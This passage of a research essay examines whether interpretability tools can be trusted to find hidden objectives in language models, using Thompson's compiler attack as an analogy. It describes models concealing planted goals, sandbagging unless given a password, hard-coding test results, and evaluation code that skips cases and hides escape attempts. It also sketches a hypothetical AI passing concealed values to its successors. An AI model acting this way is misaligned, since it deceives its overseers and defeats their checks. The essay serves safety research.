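The reference labels also came from automated labelling, so the first column partly measures agreement with another automated tool. In two other tests, the researchers could get the correct answers by experimenting on the model. In one, the explainer predicted how replacing some activations would change an answer from Qwen3 8B. A trained copy of Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time, and a trained Llama 54.1%. In the other, the explainer predicted the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question,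 and Qwen scored 83.4% to Llama's 58.1%. These results are better evidence than the first column that a model is explained more accurately by its relatives.

They do not show that a model would accurately explain something it had learned to conceal. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when much depends on them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, treats privileged access as a hypothesis and devotes a section to validating models' reports about themselves.

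An examiner can sometimes have both accuracy and some independence. On dictionary latents, the well-prepared 70-billion-parameter model lost very little accuracy, though it came from the same company and family. Qwen was more independent and lost about six points. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on whether the examiner is more worried about ordinary mistakes or shared ones.

### Evaluation code written by models

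Language models also write software, which can include the programs that test them. OpenAI's neuron-labelling project was part of a plan to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. A model that writes or repairs its own tests can affect the result without changing any of its activations.

Suppose a safety test has 500 cases and the program crashes on 40 of them. A model assigned to fix the crashes changes the code to skip any case that fails to finish. If the crashes happened because the inspected model was trying to break out of the test, this change lowers the measured rate of such attempts from 8% to zero. An honest programmer could make the same mistake, because skipping those cases looks like a sensible repair.

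Small decisions in evaluation code can have large effects. Neuronpedia's fuzzing test used a random number generator to choose which tokens to mark in the non-activating passages, but reset it to the same starting value each time. According to Chen's reconstruction, the marks therefore fell in the same places in every such passage. Chen could find the pattern because the code was public.

Model-written code is in one way a milder problem than Thompson's compiler, because the harmful instruction would be in source code that a person can read. But a reproducible build or DDC would not catch it, since both check only that the executable matches the source. A reviewer would have to understand the code well enough to notice that a reasonable-looking line gives the wrong result. If the same model reviews the code, it may miss its own mistake.

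An examiner can also run the evaluation on cases with known answers, including models with planted objectives that should fail. If the model editing the code can see those cases, it may write code that handles them correctly but others badly. Keeping the original outputs also helps, because someone else can rescore them with different software.

### Training a model on its inspector's verdict

Developers who find a sign of deception inside a model will want to remove it. They could include the inspection tool in training, so that the model gets a lower score whenever the tool raises an alarm. This could correct a fault that never shows in the model's answers. Li and colleagues suggest a related use for self-explanations, in which developers train a model's behaviour to match a good description rather than training the model to describe its behaviour accurately.

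As with probes, the objection is that such training can reward a model for evading the tool as well as for correcting the fault, even if the model does not intend to deceive anyone.

In an invented example, 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden goal. The tool flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 sound models. The developers can discard every flagged model or train the models until the tool flags none. The training would remove the goal from 60 of the 90 and only hide it in the other 30.

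| | Models with a hidden goal | Sound models | Share with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before inspection | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After discarding flagged models | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| After training until none are flagged | 40 | 960 | 4% |

Training has made the models better on average, which is the argument for it. But the tool now passes all 1,000, so it can't help anyone find the 40 that still have a hidden goal. Training would have to remove the goal from at least 89 of the 90 to match the result of discarding models.

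Discarding models that fail inspection is expensive, and it works only if new attempts produce sound ones. If the new models keep failing, the developers will change their methods until one passes, and those changes may also favour faults the tool cannot detect. This is a slower form of training on the tool's verdict, with far fewer chances to produce a fault the tool misses.

Supporters of using inspection tools during training can reply that a model has to become deceptive before it can deliberately hide deception, so frequent checks might catch the change early. This is a good reason to inspect models throughout training, but a weaker reason to train on the results, because evasion can arise without the model deliberately trying to hide anything.

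The objection would fail if a tool covered everything a model could use to represent a hidden goal. Developers cannot assume such coverage, because current dictionaries leave part of the activations unexplained and many probes fail on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

### Earlier comparisons with Thompson's attack

Thompson's compiler needed one trigger for the login program and another for the compiler itself. A misleading inspection tool corresponds at most to the first. The attack would also need a way to get into the next model.

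At least two writers have applied Thompson's argument to AI. Itay Yona's *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a LessWrong post, compares the compiler's backdoor to a neural network backdoor that responds only to specially prepared inputs. Yona notes that a sabotaged compiler could also corrupt a disassembler or any other tool the defender uses. He doubts that an advanced AI system could hide its weights from a defender this way in the foreseeable future, but thinks people should consider the possibility. Using an inspection tool to mislead an examiner about what the weights do may be easier than hiding them, because the examiner can have every weight and still receive a wrong description.

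*Is a Self-Iterating AGI Vulnerable to Thompson-style Trojans?*, a post on the cowtrix blog, describes a hypothetical AI system that helps to build its own successor. When an examiner asks which futures it values, the system says it likes the ones with lots of suffering, and the examiner tells it to change this in the next version. The system can change its successor's values, or it can train the successor to keep the old values, hide them and pass the concealment on to later versions. The second choice would reproduce both parts of Thompson's attack. The thought experiment assumes that the system wants to preserve its values and has enough control over training to do so.

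### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A simple preference can also pass from one model to another without any such plan. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without showing it the instruction, and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names a cat much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

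Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5 7B. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) later trained student models on 100,000 number sequences each. When asked which animal they loved, the students named a cat in 42% of their answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

One explanation is that a model's preferences are linked to the numbers it chooses. Amjith and colleagues cite a finding by Zur and colleagues that making a model more likely to output "owl" also made it more likely to output "087". A teacher model that favors owls may therefore produce slightly different numbers, and a student model that learns to produce the same numbers may acquire some of the preference.

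Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why this should work best when teacher and student start from the same model. A simplified version assumes that the teacher differs from the shared starting model by a small change in its weights, d. For an input x, let f(x) be the starting model's output, and let J describe how that output responds to small changes in the weights. The student starts at f(x) and takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce its squared difference from the teacher:

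```
teacher's output      f(x) + Jd
student's step        s = ηJᵀJd
overlap with d        d · s = η‖Jd‖²
```

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's weights never move against the teacher's change, and usually move partly towards it. This holds for any x, including a list of numbers unrelated to cats. If the student starts from a different model, its J is different, so the last line is no longer a square and can be negative.

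This argument covers only one small step, and moving towards the teacher does not guarantee that a particular preference will appear. The argument also does not apply directly to a teacher that has only received an instruction, because its weights are unchanged. According to Amjith and colleagues, Blank and colleagues found that such an instruction acts much like a fixed pattern added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar pattern.

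### How much depends on a shared starting model

Experiments with unrelated models have given mixed results. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from an OLMo teacher, a model from a different developer. The student did not pick up the teacher's preferences. For example, it named dogs in 5.2% of its answers, down from 10.1% before training.

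In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for smaller effects in small Pythia and OLMo models. They compared each student with control students whose teacher had no special preference, and counted the students that favoured the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did. The last column gives the typical rise in the animal's probability among only those students.

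| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the smaller shares are larger than chance would explain. With different initial weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 586. The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but having one makes it much stronger. Tang and colleagues used much smaller models than the Qwen student and tried many training settings, which may explain why they found transfer between different models when the earlier study did not.

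Findings also differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of additional weights, a common shortcut known as LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in a small Pythia model after training all of its weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

The effect can depend strongly on context. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student with a standing instruction that identified it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite animal, in 97.9% of its answers with that instruction, and in 0.9% when the instruction identified it as Qwen. Anyone who tested it only with the usual Qwen instruction would have missed the preference.

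### A preference is not a self-copying backdoor

Subliminal learning resembles Thompson's attack in that reading the input does not reveal what the new model will acquire. The number lists look as harmless as the restored compiler source did. In both cases the hidden behavior comes from the program that helped make the new one, and starting from an unrelated program removes or weakens it.

Thompson's compiler, however, copied its backdoor exactly, while a student model learns a tendency that may differ from its teacher's. Amjith and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as the students of the cat-loving teacher. They had picked up the topic but mostly not the teacher's attitude towards it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's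 preference can also make related traits more common in the student, sometimes more than the original trait.

The standard experiment ends with one student, so it does not show that a trait can reproduce itself indefinitely. If each new model acquired half of the previous model's extra preference, only about 3% would remain after five generations. Thompson's backdoor loses nothing when it is copied, because it contains the instructions for copying itself. Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model were good at passing on a preference but poor at acquiring one, while others showed the reverse, so a student that has acquired a trait may not be able to pass it on.

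Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait from the change in its weights, without seeing the number lists. Their method requires a copy of the starting model for comparison, and that model may have hidden traits of its own.

A trait can also spread to a system that uses the student as a component. When Amjith and colleagues put students of the cat-loving teacher into an image generator, in place of the model that normally reads its prompts, the share of cat pictures rose by 16.5 percentage points on prompts about a loved animal. Preferences for colours and art styles barely affected the pictures. An Activation Oracle starts as a copy of the inspected model or its ancestor, so it inherits the traits of the model it was copied from. If the inspected model also wrote the oracle's training examples, the two would meet the condition under which subliminal learning is strongest.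 The experiments measured preferences for things such as animals and colours, so it is still only a hypothesis that an inspection tool could acquire a blind spot this way.

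## Whether comparing different tools can restore trust in them

An examiner who doubts a dictionary or a probe can train another one and compare the two, much as DDC compares a compiler with a version rebuilt from its source using a second compiler. A match between compilers is convincing because people can read the source code, the build gives the same result every time, the comparison is exact, and the second compiler has a separate history. Inspection tools only partly meet these conditions.

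### A double build for a trained tool

Much of DDC would carry over to the software that trains a tool, because the reasoning that Wheeler applies to two correct builds of a compiler holds for any deterministic program. An examiner could therefore compile the training code with a trusted compiler, cT, and run the result on the supplier's inputs:

```
trainer2 = compile(training code, cT)
tool2    = run(trainer2, model weights + text + settings + seed)
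```

The seed is the starting value for the random numbers in training. If tool2 matches the supplied tool bit for bit, the supplied tool is what the training code produces. Most training code runs on an interpreter and large numerical libraries, so the examiner would have to rebuild those as well.

| Condition | In DDC | For a dictionary or probe |
|---|---|---|
| Readable source | People can read the source code of the compiler and its parent | People can read the training code, settings and text, but not the inspected model's weights |
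| Repeatable build | Usual, once timestamps and similar details are fixed | Possible, but ordinary training software does not provide it |
| Exact comparison | Covers the whole executable | Works only if the rerun uses the same recipe and seed |
| Second tool of separate descent | The suspect compiler never runs during the test | The inspected model has to run, because the tool needs its activations |

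The main obstacle is that an examiner cannot read the weights. The weights resemble the parent's source code in Wheeler's "pop-up" attack, but an examiner can read that code.

### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers store the numbers in a neural network with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change the total. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format:

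```
(65504 + (−65504)) + 1 = 1
65504 + ((−65504) + 1) = 0
```

In the second line, the sum in brackets should be −65503. The format has no such number, so the computer rounds it back to −65504.

Most AI training uses graphics processors (GPUs), which split long sums among many small units. Different GPUs combine the parts in different orders. Badash and colleagues report that the same multiplication of two short lists gives 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. Over a whole training run, such differences can build up and lead to different weights, in which case an honest examiner using a different GPU would get a mismatch.

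One remedy is to make every machine do its arithmetic in the same order. Gensyn did this for Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives identical results on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The developers published the training text, a copy of the model from every hundredth step and a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a single step on one machine, and many people together could cover the whole run. Training took about five times as long as it would have with ordinary optimised software.

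Hawkeye reproduces a GPU's calculation on an ordinary processor without changing how the GPU does it. Badash and colleagues used carefully chosen inputs to work out how three NVIDIA GPU designs add and round. Their simulator reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly in every test. An auditor must know which GPU did the original calculation, and needs other software to check operations besides matrix multiplication.

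Hawkeye comes closer than Gensyn's system to an independently developed second compiler, because its simulator is separate code that runs on a different type of chip. Every auditor of Open-1B relies on the same proprietary library, so a mistake or a backdoor in it could affect both the original run and the replay.

The examiner may also want to confirm that nobody altered the activations before the tool's training began. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a verifier can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, without slowing the original run, if the software avoids one class of operation and the operator records details such as the type of GPU and the exact weights. The operator does not have to store all the activations, because the verifier can recompute a random sample.

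### Checking part of a training run

Replaying a whole run takes at least as much computation as the run itself, so several groups have looked for checks that need less. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes keeping a signed log with a fingerprint of the weights at every update, and occasionally replaying randomly chosen updates. For a model with two billion weights, the system slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19 and increased memory use by a factor of at most 1.11.

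Random replays work best against large-scale cheating. Suppose, as a simplification, that the verifier replays each update with a probability of 1%. A trainer who falsifies 300 updates then escapes detection with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, while one who falsifies a single update escapes 99% of the time. Small-scale cheating matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues point out, a few pieces of training data can be enough to plant a backdoor.

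Liu and Sharma also review the alternatives. Cryptographic proofs can establish that every update was correct without revealing the data, but one of these systems takes up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million weights. Statistical checks use the fact that a model briefly memorizes text it has just been trained on. They can support a claim that the trainer used certain text, but they are poor at detecting text the trainer did not declare.

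*OVIG* (2026) instead compares gradients, the calculated directions in which training should change the weights. It accepts differences below a limit set by experiment, which avoids false alarms from rounding. But Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could hide harmful changes among differences that look like rounding.

These methods still require trust in something. Liu and Sharma's practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with disguised software running on the trainer's own machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers rerunning parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust. That data centre would have the same role as DDC's trusted compiler, and rival governments would have to agree on it.

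### What a perfect match would establish

If an examiner reran a dictionary's training on separate hardware, with separately written code, and got the same file, that would be good evidence that the dictionary came from the declared code, text and model. It would rule out the possibility that the developer had deleted an embarrassing latent from the finished dictionary or secretly removed some of the training text. The check is useful when the company that supplies the tool also wants its model to pass.

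The match would not show that the activations reveal everything the model can do. If the text doesn't contain the trigger for a hidden behaviour, every rerun will produce the same dictionary, with no latent for that trigger. An exact rerun of the labelling would also reproduce any wrong labels.

Verifying the inspected model's own training has the same limit. Donaghy and colleagues say that their audit can expose a backdoor planted with undisclosed data, which is an advantage over an ordinary open model. But an auditor can know the training text without knowing what the model learned from it, so their claim that the audit lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present" goes too far. The number lists in the subliminal-learning experiments would pass such an audit, although they can make a model favor cats.

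### Two honest dictionaries seldom match

An exact rerun repeats the tool's blind spots, so an examiner may prefer to train a different tool and look for differences. In DDC, examiners investigate any unexplained difference. That rule would be useless for dictionaries because separately trained ones differ so much.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched each latent in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other. They counted the pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both for the weights that detect the latent and for those that write it back into the activations. A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.

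For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each shared 30% of them. An examiner who investigated every unmatched latent in one dictionary would have about 92,000 to check, though nobody had tampered with anything. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's 32,768 latents, or 11,500, had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

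Some of the unmatched latents pick out recognizable patterns. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned counterpart in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. The latents that were active least often tended to be missing from every other dictionary, which is a problem for an examiner looking for a rare trigger.

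The figures depend on the type of dictionary. Older designs with an L1 penalty agree more, and earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries found that they shared over 90% of their latents. Longer training also increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it.

More training might not produce one correct dictionary, because there may not be one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether latents could be the basic units of a model's activations. Such a set of units would have to be unique and complete, and no unit in it could be divided further.

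One test of completeness added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had been missing information. Others made the reconstructions worse, because the smaller dictionary already covered the same information in another form.

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents could be divided by training a second dictionary on the directions of the first. A latent for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The sparsity penalty helps explain this. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A large one can learn all nine combinations and use only one latent for the same square, which lowers the penalty. Both descriptions are accurate. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing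 a dictionary's size to suit the task, so two competent examiners could reasonably produce different lists of latents.

A latent that appears in many dictionaries probably reflects something stable in the activations. But the model may not use it, and the latent's label may be wrong. Tools can also agree because they share a weakness, as the older deception probes did on the formatting test.

### Audits of planted-objective models

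Since AI inspection tools can't be compared bit for bit, researchers compare them by their results. They plant a secret in a model and count how often each tool helps someone find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind in 2025. Their model had learned to please the reward models that score answers during training, and they had also trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective without being told what it was. Dictionaries were one of several techniques in the audit, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) notes that teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and four teams.

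Britain's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models. It made two of them do badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were sound. It also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the examiners.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and flagging all three sound ones. The methods often contradicted each other. The probes correctly flagged one underperforming model, but the red team's odd habits also triggered them on sound models. The blue team did not know which evidence to believe and relied too heavily on the transcripts.

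In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example brought out the full ability of both underperforming models. But this training sometimes improved sound models as well, and the team still got only two of the five right.

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to disclose it, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

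The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the most successful tool. That tool used another language model to write many document openings, which the inspected model continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that used the model's internals were less successful. Activation Oracles and one form of steering (adding a fixed pattern to the activations) helped on some models, while dictionaries helped little overall.

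### Did unlike tools catch different cases?

On some of the models in AuditBench, they did:

| Hidden behaviour | Conversation alone | With an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 with transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor |
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 with Petri's transcripts |
| Criticises AI regulation (one version of the model) | 1 of 16 | 8 of 16 with a dictionary, 14 with an Activation Oracle, 15 with the document tool |
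| Praises only Anthropic's researchers (two versions) | Rarely | 15 and 14 of 16 with a tool that makes the model write the user's messages |

No tool that looked inside the model helped with the last behaviour. The user-message tool worked because the model imitated its training data and invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed to work for different employers and noticed the favouritism.

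In the third row, a finding from one tool was tested with another. The dictionary's active latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government. The latents alone proved nothing, but they prompted the agent to ask the model about AI policy, and the model's answers revealed the bias. Most disagreements between inspection tools are uninformative, but when one leads to a specific question, asking the model that question can settle the disagreement.

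The tools failed together on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession. Success across all tools averaged 22.2%. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the covariance between the tools was probably positive, because a model that was hard for one tool was usually hard for the others.

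These results depend on models with planted objectives, which have limitations as tests. *The Model Organism Lottery* found that Activation Oracles' success varied substantially with how researchers had planted a behaviour, even when the behaviour was equally strong. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether a tool's gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Planted models can also contain accidental clues. Sheshadri and colleagues had to retrain some of theirs after discovering that, because of an error in the training data, the models had learned to add a made-up user reply to their answers.

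### Which differences are worth having

Wheeler's advice on diversity can be applied to inspection tools, though each kind of difference protects against a different problem.

A dictionary and a set of interview questions have less in common than two dictionaries trained with different seeds, which depend on the same activations and training objective. But methods that rely on what a model says may share a weakness. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases. Audits that used only the models' outputs succeeded more often on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Adding another interview technique may therefore do little to expose a bias that the model never mentions.

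*Pando* (2026) tested models that explained themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, ordinary prompting did at least as well as every method that examined the model's internals. For the other two cases, the study highlights gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input affects the output. This suggests that a comparison should include at least one tool that doesn't depend on the model's own account.

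Training each dictionary on different text increases the chance that a rare trigger will appear in at least one training set. Suppose that a trigger appears once in a billion tokens and each dictionary trains on 100 million. If ten dictionaries share the same text, the chance that it contains the trigger is about 10%. If each has its own text, the chance that at least one of the texts contains it is about 63%. However, one appearance would rarely be enough to produce a latent, and no amount of ordinary text will help if the trigger is a password that only the attacker knows.

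A labelling model from a second company may correct some of the first model's misreadings. But language models often make the same mistakes, and both would normally see the same selected passages. Giving the second model different passages, including near misses, is probably as important as changing the model.

An inspection tool made before a model's last round of training cannot have adapted to anything that round added. The same reasoning favours an old compiler in DDC. AuditBench used a ready-made dictionary for the original Llama model, so the hidden behaviours had no influence on it, and it still helped to expose the opposition to AI regulation. But an old tool may not be able to read what is new, since further training can change the activations and the old dictionary has no latents for concepts that only the new model has learned.

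A developer could withhold some inspection tools from both training and the choice between candidate models, much as the owners of a trusted compiler might keep it secret. Neither process could then favour a model for evading those tools. This protection is incomplete if a withheld probe closely resembles one the developer used, since a model that evades the used probe may also evade the withheld one. The protection also weakens if the developer keeps changing the model until the withheld tool detects no problem.

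The examiner keeps one advantage from DDC, the ability to act last. After a model's weights are fixed, people can still invent tools that did not exist during its training.

### What the silence of several tools is worth

Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden objective, and that an examiner applies several tools to one model without any of them raising an alarm. For the moment, assume that the tools never raise false alarms. If p is the share of models with a hidden objective and m is the share of those objectives that every tool misses, then:

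```
P(hidden objective | no alarm) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)
```

If three tools each catch 70% of hidden objectives and miss cases independently, the probability m that all three miss one is 0.3³, or 0.027. If none of them finds a hidden objective, the probability that there is one falls from 10% to 0.3%.

Now suppose that 15% of hidden objectives are of a kind that no tool can detect. Each tool still catches 70% overall, so it must catch 0.70/0.85, or about 82%, of the rest:

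```
m = 0.15 + 0.85 × (1 − 0.70/0.85)³ = 0.1547
P(hidden objective | no alarm) = 0.01547 / 0.91547 = 1.7%
```

The examiner would see the same three silent tools in both situations, but the risk is more than five times as high in the second. Adding more tools of this sort soon stops helping:

| Silent tools | Independent misses | 15% escape every tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
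| 3 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| Any number | Approaches 0 | Never below 1.6% |

The limit is 0.015/0.915, which is the risk that remains if the tools catch everything except the undetectable 15%.

A weak tool can reduce the risk more than a strong one if it works differently from the tools already in use. After the first three tools, a fourth of the same kind lowers the risk only from 1.69% to 1.65%. If the fourth tool instead catches just 30% of hidden objectives, but these include half of those the other tools can never detect, the risk falls to about 0.9%, so an examiner who ranked tools by overall success rate would choose the less useful one.

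If the tools raise false alarms, fewer models pass and a pass is less reassuring. Suppose each tool also flags 20% of sound models, independently of the others. Only about half of the sound models will then pass all three, and in the example with undetectable objectives, the risk for a model that passes rises from 1.7% to 3.2%. The developer also has to decide what to do about the other half. This worry seems realistic, because the blue team in the sandbagging game flagged every sound model in its first attempt.

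All of these percentages are invented, and existing audits cannot supply measured ones. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, and the agent knew to look for one, so the main results contain no false-alarm rate. The share of objectives that no tool detects is even harder to estimate. Researchers can measure it for objectives they planted themselves, but they would not know to count a natural objective that every tool missed.

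### The case for a portfolio of imperfect tools

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and a co-author of Leask's study, argued in 2025 for using a portfolio of imperfect methods. The calculation above supports this if the methods fail on different cases. In AuditBench, questioning the model, reading its activations and making it write the user's messages each exposed something that another approach often missed. A deliberate attacker would also have to defeat all of the methods. A portfolio does not require a perfect dictionary, which may not exist.

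Sceptics can answer that extra tools sometimes make an examiner worse. In AuditBench, steering models towards honesty reduced the agent's success from 35.5% to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent wasted effort on them. Agents given Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and missed behaviours they would normally have found. An agent can also fail to use helpful evidence. When one model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the dictionary showed latents for the format of such tasks, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

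Some of these failures may be due to the agent, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model and Sheshadri and colleagues expect stronger agents to use tools better. A human team with more time might also have ignored the false leads, though the blue team in the sandbagging game failed to.

*Pando* warns that a tool that looks inside a model may appear to help only because it leads the examiner to ask better questions, which the examiner could have asked without it. The study therefore recommends comparing the tool with a method that gets the same number of questions and answers. A portfolio of tools may also be less varied than it seems, because several of them could be finding the same evidence in the model's answers.

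The portfolio's supporters have the better case when the aim is to find problems. An examiner can test a suspicion by questioning the model, so a tool that is often wrong can still be worth using if it leads to one discovery. But if a developer wants to cite a row of clean results as a reason to release a model, the sceptics are more convincing, because the value of those results depends on how many hidden objectives every tool in the portfolio misses. The hardest models in AuditBench suggest that the number could be large.
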